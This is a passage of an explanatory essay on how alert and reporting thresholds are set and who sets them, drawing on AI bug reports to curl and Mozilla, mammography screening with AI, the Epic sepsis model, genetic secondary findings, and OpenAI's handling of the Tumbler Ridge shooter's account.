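Of the reports in this batch, 11% identified vulnerabilities and 91% identified bugs of any kind. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, but most of the others pointed to something worth fixing. Stenberg complained that they were "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". An agent could be well calibrated about whether code is faulty and still send curl nine claimed vulnerabilities for every one the team accepts.

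The curl team also now more often classes a problem as an ordinary bug when it seems too unlikely to matter. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes AI models finding strange combinations of options that do something unexpected but that nobody is likely to use. An agent that learned from the reports curl accepted a year ago would therefore overestimate how many the team will accept now.

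Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, and keeps only more serious ones private. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions have fallen below high severity. Stenberg doesn't expect the change to reduce the work on each report, but he hopes more people will share it. The drawback is that attackers may learn of a flaw slightly earlier.

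The curl team also considered dismissing every low-severity report, but it can't raise its threshold that far on its own. The CVE programme, which gives vulnerabilities public identification numbers, has an appeals process. Stenberg explains that if curl refused to give a real vulnerability a number, someone else would assign one.

He welcomes AI findings from people who do more of the work. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he praises Aisle, a security company whose AI tools and engineers have found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. He credits a "team of skilled humans" for the findings, and Aisle's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code.

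### Why Mozilla wanted findings in bulk

Anthropic's work on Mozilla's Firefox browser began with a single bug in early 2026, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). While three Anthropic researchers checked the bug before reporting it, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. After Anthropic had shared a few more vulnerabilities that its staff had checked by hand, Mozilla encouraged it to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, including crashes that Anthropic wasn't sure had security implications.

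Mozilla's own account, *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, doesn't mention this request. It describes an effort to extend the search to the rest of the browser and says the reports' small test cases let engineers verify each bug quickly. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) adds that Mozilla asked Anthropic to have Claude look for more bugs after confirming the first. These accounts are consistent, but the detail about skipping validation comes only from Anthropic.

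Even by Anthropic's account, the findings Mozilla asked for were inputs that had already crashed the browser, not raw suspicions, so there was little doubt that something was wrong. Anthropic could submit them without checking whether each crash mattered for security, which Mozilla's engineers were better placed to judge.

Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which Mozilla counted 22 (20%) as vulnerabilities and 90 as other bugs. The share at curl was not much lower, at 11%, and curl's reports also came with test cases, so severity probably better explains why Mozilla was so much more welcoming. Mozilla rated 14 of its vulnerabilities as high severity, while curl rated all five of its own as low. Mozilla also had several engineering teams to work on the reports. One of its engineers, Brian Grinstead, told Axios that it had mobilised much as it would for a security incident.

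Mozilla has since built its own system, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Earlier attempts, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. The new system writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and dismisses any it can't reproduce. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found this way, 180 of them high severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, a number few open-source projects could match.

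Mozilla and curl also treat doubt about harm differently. Mozilla rates certain kinds of memory error as high severity without checking whether an attacker could exploit them, which lowers the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug and saves the time needed to write an attack. curl's maintainers increasingly want a reason to think that a problem would hurt real users. An agent that reports to both projects would need to estimate that harm separately from the probability that the code is faulty, which could be close to 100% in both cases.

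### Too many false reports, or too many real ones

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, have had similar trouble. In October 2026 Google paused its programme for open-source software, saying that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. It expects to give an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing. The software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April for the same reason.

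HackerOne gave a different reason when, on 27 March, it paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which pooled donations to pay for vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. HackerOne (2026) said that AI was helping people find vulnerabilities faster than projects could fix them, and it didn't mention false reports. The programme had paid only for vulnerabilities that a project had already confirmed, fixed and disclosed, so false reports took no money from its fund, but maintainers still had to check them.

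A stricter threshold would help with Google's problem but would do much less for HackerOne's. If a project already has more real vulnerabilities than it can fix, even an agent with perfect precision can add to the backlog. The agent can help by reporting the most serious vulnerabilities first or by sending a working fix. Eleven of the bugs Anthropic reported to curl were still unfixed almost two weeks after the batch arrived. Many reports included proposed patches, but most fixes still took human effort.

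Payment may also encourage people to report too much. Someone who earns money for a true report and loses nothing for a false one has a reason to report even a finding they think is only 1% likely to be real, because someone else does the checking. Removing the reward weakens that incentive, and projects can still accept good reports. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the software project Node.js stopped paying rewards when it lost funding from the Internet Bug Bounty, but still accepts and assesses reports.

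### What an AI filter throws away

A project with too many findings could have another AI model discard the weak ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on add-on packages for AI agents in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. They used a deliberately sensitive automated scan to flag 848 packages that might let an attacker run code, then reviewed every case by hand and confirmed 315 (37.1%). They also tried three filters on the same cases. One used fixed rules to remove known harmless patterns. The other two used an AI judge, which read the lines around the suspicious code in one and the whole function in the other.

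The precision and recall they report imply roughly these numbers:

| Filter | Precision | Recall | False reports left | Real problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 100% | 533 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 41.9% | 99.7% | 435 | 1 |
| AI judge, nearby lines | 60.0% | 90.5% | 190 | 30 |
| AI judge, whole function | 66.5% | 63.5% | 101 | 115 |

The fixed rules remove nearly 100 false reports and lose only one real problem, so almost anyone should use them. Replacing them with the first AI judge removes another 245 false reports but loses 29 more real problems, which is worthwhile for a recipient whose threshold is above about 11%. The second judge removes 89 more false reports than the first but loses 85 more real problems, so it makes sense only at a threshold of about 49% or higher. The bank from the opening example, at 4%, should use the fixed rules, and the volunteer, at 40%, should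 use the first judge. Li and colleagues wanted an accurate count, so they kept reviewing by hand instead of relying on any of these filters.

Recall in this table covers only what the scan flagged. Li and colleagues estimate that the scan's first stage found about 89% of the vulnerable packages it should have, so some would have gone undetected even with a perfect filter. Wrongly discarding real problems can also matter more when they are rare. Another scan flagged 433 packages that might print passwords or other secrets, but only 22 did. The AI judge's precision was 81% to 89%, but it missed five or six of the 22.

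*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, found a better trade-off for ordinary bugs. The researchers collected 433 alarms from an automated code scanner, 328 of them false. Each alarm took developers 10 to 20 minutes to check. The best filter combined a language model with an analysis of whether the program could reach the suspected bug. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also removed 12% to 25% of the real bugs.

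With Claude Opus 4, the filter removed about 308 false alarms and lost 13 real bugs. That saves 51 to 103 hours of checking, or 4 to 8 hours for every real bug lost. This would be worthwhile for minor bugs, but not for a flaw that could expose customers' data. Asking the same model whether each alarm was real worked much worse, removing only 26% of the false alarms while losing 17% of the real bugs.

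These results may overstate how well the filter works, because Du and colleagues left out alarms that Tencent's reviewers couldn't settle, which were probably among the hardest. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Neither study had people use the filters in their daily work.

A filter's accuracy also depends on what the recipient counts as a real problem. Li and colleagues looked at 1,419 packages that relied on software with a known vulnerability. Of these, 44.2% used that software when they ran, but only 3.3% let input from the AI agent reach the vulnerable part. A filter could therefore be right about nearly every alert when judged by whether the package uses the software, and wrong about most when judged by whether agent input can reach the vulnerable part.

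Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks, have the same difficulty. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives*. The analysts confirmed that false alarms were very common but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", which are correct detections of behaviour that is legitimate in that organisation. For example, an alert about someone copying a large database at night might be accurate but useless to an analyst who knows that the company makes its backups then. An agent that doesn't know about the backups can't avoid such alerts by getting better at detecting copying.

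### Who sets the threshold and what they learn

The people who read the reports don't always set the threshold. OpenAI chose the Codex reviewer's default, although developers can override it with their own guidelines. At Google, one platform team set the same limit for every check, and developers' clicks showed when a check exceeded it. Mozilla worked out its terms with Anthropic. Curl's maintainers decide what to call a vulnerability, within the CVE programme's limits, but the people and companies searching the code decide what to send them.

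Those who send findings do at least get feedback on them. OpenAI can see which comments lead to a change in the code. Ben Asher and colleagues say Mozilla's openness about how it assessed reports helped them send only test cases it cared about. curl now publishes its verdicts on less serious reports, so Anthropic can see how curl's team judged each of the 45 findings and could use those verdicts to correct its severity ratings.

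Feedback about misses is much harder to get, because people can't judge findings they never saw. Trębacz and colleagues have some indirect evidence, since fewer changes needed a bug fix after being merged. Li and colleagues tested for misses more directly by checking a random sample of 50 findings that their fixed rules had discarded. None was a real vulnerability, which suggests that at most about 6% of the discarded findings were. An agent that reports to the volunteer could have someone else check a small sample of what it withholds from her. Without that check, she will soon notice if her threshold is too low, but she may learn that it is too high only when a withheld bug causes damage.

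## Medical screening: thresholds set by programmes, hospitals and patients

A software maintainer may never learn which bugs an agent held back, but a missed breast cancer usually causes symptoms within a few years. Screening programmes can therefore count both missed cancers and false alarms, and doctors have argued about the right threshold for decades. Radiologists look at each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and ask a small share of women to come back for more tests. Doctors call this "recall", but "callback" is clearer here because recall also means the share of real problems that a detector reports.

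### How many healthy women to call back

American radiologists call back about twice as many women as British radiologists do, but find about as many cancers. UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003) describes a comparison of 5.5 million mammograms from women of similar ages in the two countries. Tanner reported for CBS News that, among women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram, one large American programme called back 14.4% and the British programme 7.6%. The researchers projected that 40% to 50% of American women would have at least one false alarm in ten years of screening, compared with 15% of women in England, partly because the English programme invites women only every three years.

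The mammograms date from the 1990s, but American callback rates are still 10% to 12% per screening round, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports that 68,664 women in England went for further checks in 2023–24 and 16,677 of them had cancer, a precision of 24%. The following year's figures, in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), imply that about 1.95 million women were screened in 2023–24, so the callback rate was about 3.5%.

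British radiologists might be better at reading mammograms, since they had to read at least 5,000 a year, while American doctors had to read only 480. But the UCSF researchers also pointed to British national targets for low callback rates and American lawsuits over missed cancers, which would affect the threshold even if both groups were equally skilled. Blanks, Given-Wilson and colleagues assume in *An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests* that the gap mostly reflects how each country weighs false alarms against missed cancers.

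Their English data make that plausible. They compared 80 screening units with different callback rates and modelled how many more cancers a unit finds as it calls back more women. The curve rises steeply and then goes almost flat, so two countries can have very different callback rates but similar detection rates. The table shows the downsides of raising the callback rate along the flat part of the curve.

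| Screening round | Rise in callback rate | False callbacks per extra cancer | Chance that an extra callback finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6% to 7.0% | 90 | 1.1% |
| First | 7.0% to 10.6% | 585 | 0.2% |
| Later | 2.6% to 4.0% | 45 | 2.2% |
| Later | 4.0% to 6.1% | 317 | 0.3% |

When 7% of women are called back at a first screen, about 10% of those called back have cancer. But of the extra women called back when the rate rises from 4.6% to 7%, only about one in 90 has a cancer of the kind counted in the table.

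The table leaves out low- and intermediate-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells inside a milk duct that may never spread. Detection of these rose steadily with the callback rate, without levelling off. Screening with a lower threshold therefore finds more disease that might never have hurt anyone, so some correct detections do harm.

Very low callback rates can also harm patients. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *Fewer mammography recalls associated with higher rates of breast cancers* describes a study by the radiologist Elizabeth Burnside and colleagues of 5.1 million British screening episodes. They estimated that 80 to 84 extra callbacks would prevent one interval cancer, a cancer that appears between screening rounds. Burnside argues that programmes should have a minimum callback rate as well as the usual maximum.

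The Netherlands used to call back 1% of the women it screened for breast cancer, until advisers persuaded it to aim for about 2%. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that target was still right by having 21 radiologists rate how suspicious each mammogram looked as they did their normal work. The radiologists flagged 2.26% of mammograms. Their ratings imply that flagging one more mammogram in every 100 would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000, while flagging one fewer would find 0.65 fewer.

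Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists are working at about the best point, because the curve bends there. But the bend shows only where extra callbacks become less likely to find a cancer. Raising the rate would still find one more cancer for about every 34 extra women flagged, which is fewer women per cancer than in any row of the English table. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of finding a cancer, as in the formula for treatment thresholds. Van der Waal and colleagues say that choosing the range is a matter of policy.

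### Where AI fits in, and who chose its cut-offs

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden, the MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed two readers. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading. The system, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms.

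PRAIM, a German study of about 462,000 women, used an AI system made by the company Vara, with two cut-offs. The system labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal". If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms to be clear, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The system gave no assessment of mammograms between the two cut-offs.

The results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, for MASAI and from Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, for PRAIM:

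| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Callbacks that found cancer | 30% | 26% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In MASAI, screening with AI detected 76 more cancers than screening without it, with only seven more false callbacks. Lowering the threshold alone could not produce that result on the English curve, where every extra cancer detected comes with dozens of false callbacks. The AI and radiologists together were more accurate than radiologists alone, and they needed 44% fewer readings.

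Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the AI prevented later ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The result met the trial's main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse, but the difference could be due to chance. There were about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, compared with 76 extra cancers found at screening. The next screening round may have caught some of the remaining extra cancers anyway, and some might never have caused trouble. Sensitivity, or recall in the detector's sense, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

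PRAIM was larger but not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, and some used it mostly for those the AI had already labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and the result held up in several checks, but MASAI is stronger evidence that the AI caused the improvement. PRAIM also didn't measure the total work saved. Radiologists spent 43% less time on mammograms labelled normal than on the rest. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, readings would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI.

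The safety net shows that a sensitive alert can be useful when it is quick to check. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and found 204 cancers as a result. Only about 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, but the median reading time for these mammograms was 99 seconds. A false callback is much worse than a false alert, which is a good reason to let the AI alert the radiologist at a lower threshold than the one for calling the woman back.

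Neither study asked women where to put the cut-offs. PRAIM set its cut-offs using older German mammograms, on which the AI labelled about 60% of cases normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. Transpara's developer had calibrated its scores so that each score would go to about a tenth of mammograms. The MASAI team added its own cut-off at 9.8 to pick out the riskiest 1%, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The team told radiologists to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

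The radiologists used that exception freely. In the trial's first 40,000 AI-supported screenings, 490 mammograms were above the cut-off. Radiologists called back only 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer, a precision of 72%. If they had called back all 490, precision could have been as low as 28%. The AI's cut-off determined which women got special attention, but the radiologists set the final threshold for calling them back.

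An American hospital system that serves many poorer patients flagged the top 10% of risk scores because its staff could handle that many, according to *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* used a developer's recommended cut-off of 10 out of 100. It also found that a cut-off of 10.5 would match the average human reader's sensitivity, while 4.5 would match the reader's rate of clearing healthy women.

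Hologic sold a breast cancer detection tool with nine combinations of settings for two kinds of abnormality. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, mention it as an example of adjustable alerts and complain that some such tools come without guidance on how to choose a setting. A clinic can make little use of the nine combinations unless it knows how many false alerts and missed cancers each will produce with its own patients.

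A fixed cut-off may also start to give different results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British sites, its scores differed enough from those in earlier tests that the threshold needed recalibrating. Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of one system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. A clinic that had two radiologists read only the top-scoring mammograms would therefore get different results after the update, even with the same cut-off.

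### What women say they would accept

Women differ widely in how many false positives from mammography they would accept to save one life. *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results and detection of ductal carcinoma in situ* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of 479 American women who had not had breast cancer. Of these, 63% thought 500 or more false positives per life saved was reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. Women who had been through a false alarm themselves were just as tolerant.

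A later French study found much less tolerance for false positives. In *Women's Benefits and Harms Trade-Offs in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Sicsic, Pelletier-Fleury and Moumjid had women choose between imaginary screening programmes with different benefits and harms. The researchers calculated from these choices that the average woman would accept about 48 false positives to prevent one death from breast cancer.

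The country may explain some of this difference, but how the questions were asked probably matters more. Schwartz and colleagues asked women directly for an acceptable number, whereas the French women had to give something up with each choice. Only 8% of the American women thought that a mammogram could harm someone without cancer, so many of them may have considered a false positive almost harmless.

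These answers would lead to very different thresholds. Suppose one in ten of the extra cancers in the English table would have killed the woman if found later. At later screens, raising the callback rate from 2.6% to 4% would then cause about 450 false callbacks per life saved, and raising it from 4% to 6.1% would cause about 3,200. Most of the American women would accept the first increase and more than a third would accept both, while the average French woman would reject both.

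To give each woman her own threshold, a programme would first need a reliable probability of cancer for each mammogram, but radiologists usually just decide whether to call the woman back. Even the Dutch suspicion ratings only ranked mammograms, without giving a probability. The programme would also have to ask millions of women about their preferences, and their answers seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded.

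A woman's choice of threshold also affects other people. Her callback takes up an appointment that someone else may need, and Blanks and colleagues say that a unit's callback rate rarely changes much once the unit has settled how much work its clinic will do. A common standard also makes it easier to spot a unit that is missing cancers. If each woman set her own threshold, a low callback rate might be due to poor reading or to patients who wanted to avoid false alarms.

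For now, if a woman dislikes the programme's threshold, her main choice is whether to attend. That is a poor substitute for setting her own threshold, because if she stays away to avoid a false alarm, she also gives up the chance of finding an obvious cancer.

Programmes can still vary the threshold between groups without asking about preferences. England already has separate callback targets for first and later screens. Burnside's results suggest that age matters too. AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* reports her estimates that preventing one interval cancer takes 89 to 96 extra callbacks among women aged 50 to 54, but only 55 to 58 among those aged 65 to 69. If those estimates are right, moving some callbacks from the younger group to the older one would prevent more interval cancers with the same total number of callbacks.

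### A cut-off for each hospital: the Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors want to start antibiotics early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, built a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients for sepsis risk. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and each hospital chose its own.

The best-known test of the original version is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021). They applied a cut-off of 6 to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis:

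| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. These figures give a $d'$ of about 0.5, compared with 2.93 for the bug-hunting agent in the first worked example. Lowering the cut-off to 5 would have reduced misses but increased false alarms, and raising it to 8 would have done the opposite, but no cut-off could have made the model good at detecting sepsis.

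A cut-off that a hospital sets once can also start producing far more alerts later. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic began, although the cut-off stayed the same. Many of the new patients were very ill, so the extra alerts weren't necessarily wrong, but staff had to handle more than twice as many per patient when the pandemic was already straining hospitals.

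Epic revised the model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A model fitted to other hospitals may rank a hospital's own patients badly, and changing the cut-off would not correct the ranking.

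The use of antibiotic orders mattered because an alert that follows the doctor's own suspicion gives her no new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model on Michigan patients. Its AUROC was 0.62 for scores produced before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and about the level of chance for scores that were also produced before doctors had recognised the illness. An alert can therefore look accurate in hospital records while giving almost no useful warning.

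A weak model may still help if someone acts on it quickly. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 patients in an American emergency department to normal care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic alert. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. This doesn't contradict the Michigan results, because pharmacists shared the work of responding and emergency patients have had less time to be diagnosed than those already on a ward. A hospital has to test the alert where its staff will use it.

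### Genetic findings the patient didn't ask about

A laboratory that sequences a patient's genes to find the cause of her epilepsy, for example, may also find a variant that raises her risk of breast cancer. Geneticists call this a secondary finding. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories look for such variants in 56 genes linked to serious conditions that doctors can prevent or treat, and report any they found regardless of the patient's wishes.

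Many people objected that patients have a right not to know, and in 2014 the college changed its advice so that patients could opt out before the analysis. In a 2015 policy statement, the college argued that counselling patients about every disorder on a changing list was impractical, so patients had to accept or decline the whole list of genes. The list has since grown to more than 80 genes.

The college also sets how certain a laboratory must be before it reports a finding. Laboratories report secondary findings classed as "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic" and withhold "variants of uncertain significance". In *Standards and guidelines for the interpretation of sequence variants* (2015), Richards, Aziz and colleagues define "likely" as more than 90% certain. This is one of the few cases in medicine where a professional body has published a reporting threshold as a probability.

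The 90% is the probability that the variant can cause disease. The patient's chance of getting ill may be much lower, because many people with a harmful variant stay healthy.

Such a strict threshold makes sense because a false report could lead a healthy woman to have her ovaries removed, and most uncertain variants turn out to be harmless. In *Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing*, Mersch, Brown and colleagues (2018) looked at uncertain variants that a large laboratory later reclassified. About 91% moved towards harmless and 9% towards harmful. Variants the laboratory couldn't reclassify may be different, but reporting every uncertain variant would probably produce many more false alarms than useful warnings.

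The threshold also depends on why the patient had the test. If a woman is tested because of a strong family history of breast cancer, the laboratory will often report an uncertain variant in a breast cancer gene. Her family history makes the variant more likely to be harmful, and her doctor can test relatives to see whether those who had the disease also carry it. The laboratory would not report the same variant if it turned up during a search for the cause of a patient's epilepsy.

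### Who bears the errors, and how doctors find the misses

Patients rarely set these thresholds, though they suffer most from both false alarms and missed cancers. A woman called back unnecessarily has to worry and may have a biopsy, and van der Waal and colleagues note that the experience may put her off future screening. The programme pays for the extra tests. A woman whose cancer is missed may need harsher treatment or die, and in the United States the radiologist may be sued. A doctor who can be sued for a miss but faces no penalty for a false alarm has a reason to call back more women than patients might want.

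With sepsis alerts, the hospital's management may choose the cut-off, nurses and doctors spend time on false alerts, and the patient suffers if sepsis goes unnoticed. Patients have the most formal control in genetics, but they can choose only between the college's threshold and hearing nothing.

People who set a screening threshold can use follow-up to find out what they are missing. British screening centres exchange data with cancer registries, so they can identify women whose cancer appeared after a clear mammogram. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) reports 0.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after screening, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third. Because the registries include women who were not called back, the programme can estimate its misses without giving every healthy woman more tests.

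However, an interval cancer doesn't prove that the threshold was too high. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). In the other 82, the tumour was invisible to them or had not yet appeared, so a more cautious radiologist would probably have missed it too. Even the 37 may overstate how many cancers a lower threshold would have caught, because a tumour is easier to see when you know the woman had one.

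Follow-up can also test the decision to ignore an AI. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years how many of those women developed cancer. Hospitals can run a similar check for sepsis much sooner, because their medical records include patients who never triggered an alert. The Michigan researchers used such records to count 1,709 missed cases.

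Genetic misses are harder to find. A variant withheld from the report may turn out years later to be harmful, but neither the patient nor her doctor knows she has it. Unless the laboratory rechecks its old results and contacts her, she may not learn of the miss until she develops the disease.

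## Content moderation: when a platform tells the police, a parent or a reviewer

Like a screening programme, a platform that looks for violent threats searches a huge number of people for a very rare danger. A false positive may send the police to an innocent person's home, while a miss can allow an attack that kills several people. A school shooting in Canada in 2026 started a public dispute about how sure an AI company must be before it contacts the police.

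### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The company's leaders overruled them, and OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police.

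On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and then herself, according to the lawsuit described in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said that it had flagged and banned her in June 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

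OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had considered a police referral but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required. After her name became public, OpenAI also discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed.

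A lower reporting threshold can prevent misses like the first account, where OpenAI noticed the danger but did not report it. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have stopped the shooting eight months later.

OpenAI's test also combined two questions, how likely the violence is ("credible") and how soon it might happen ("imminent"). A reviewer could have been right that nothing was about to happen in June and still have missed a real danger. A platform that reports only imminent threats won't report an attack that is months away, however likely that attack is.

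OpenAI has since loosened both parts of the test. O'Leary wrote that a user may now qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025, but that doesn't show how many harmless users would also qualify.

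According to the letter, OpenAI began revising its criteria with experts "several months" earlier, which must have been before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI might have found Van Rootselaar's account by reviewing those it had banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold has good reason to review the findings it recently withheld, as a genetics laboratory might recheck old results.

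### What Canada asked for

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. At their request, the company agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. These commitments were voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

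British Columbia wanted a law requiring AI companies to report violent content to the police. The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June without that requirement. The culture minister, Marc Miller, told the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, that he wanted guidelines on reporting instead, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

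According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Chatbot companies would have to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and how many notifications they made. They could leave confidential technical information out of the public version, so outsiders might still not learn the exact cut-offs.

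The government could still add a duty to report to the police later, because the bill lets it make regulations on what a chatbot company must do when a user expresses an intention to kill. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, seeking damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. More than 30 victims' families and survivors had already brought their own cases. Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, but law professor Robert Diab told The Canadian Press that existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

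The bill was not yet law as of 5 December 2026. A parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### How low should the threshold be?

The argument for a lower threshold is that a report that lets police prevent a shooting may save many lives, which could justify checking many people who turn out to be harmless. The police can also combine a weak warning with things the company doesn't know, such as whether the person owns a gun.

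The case against it starts from the base rate. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 will attempt a serious attack this year. Its software flags 40 of the attackers and 50,000 other people, or one in 10,000 of the rest. Human reviewers then decide which of these to report to the police. With invented but plausible error rates, a strict and a loose threshold might produce these results:

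| Reviewers' threshold | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36 | 500 | 6.7% |
| Loose | 39 | 5,000 | 0.8% |

With the loose threshold, the software identifies three more attackers but makes 4,500 more false reports. If each report took police ten hours and they could stop one of those three attackers, preventing that attack would take about 45,000 extra hours, or a year's work for about 25 officers. Some people would consider that worthwhile, but the officers could have used the time to prevent other crimes. Neither threshold helps with the ten attackers whom the software never flagged.

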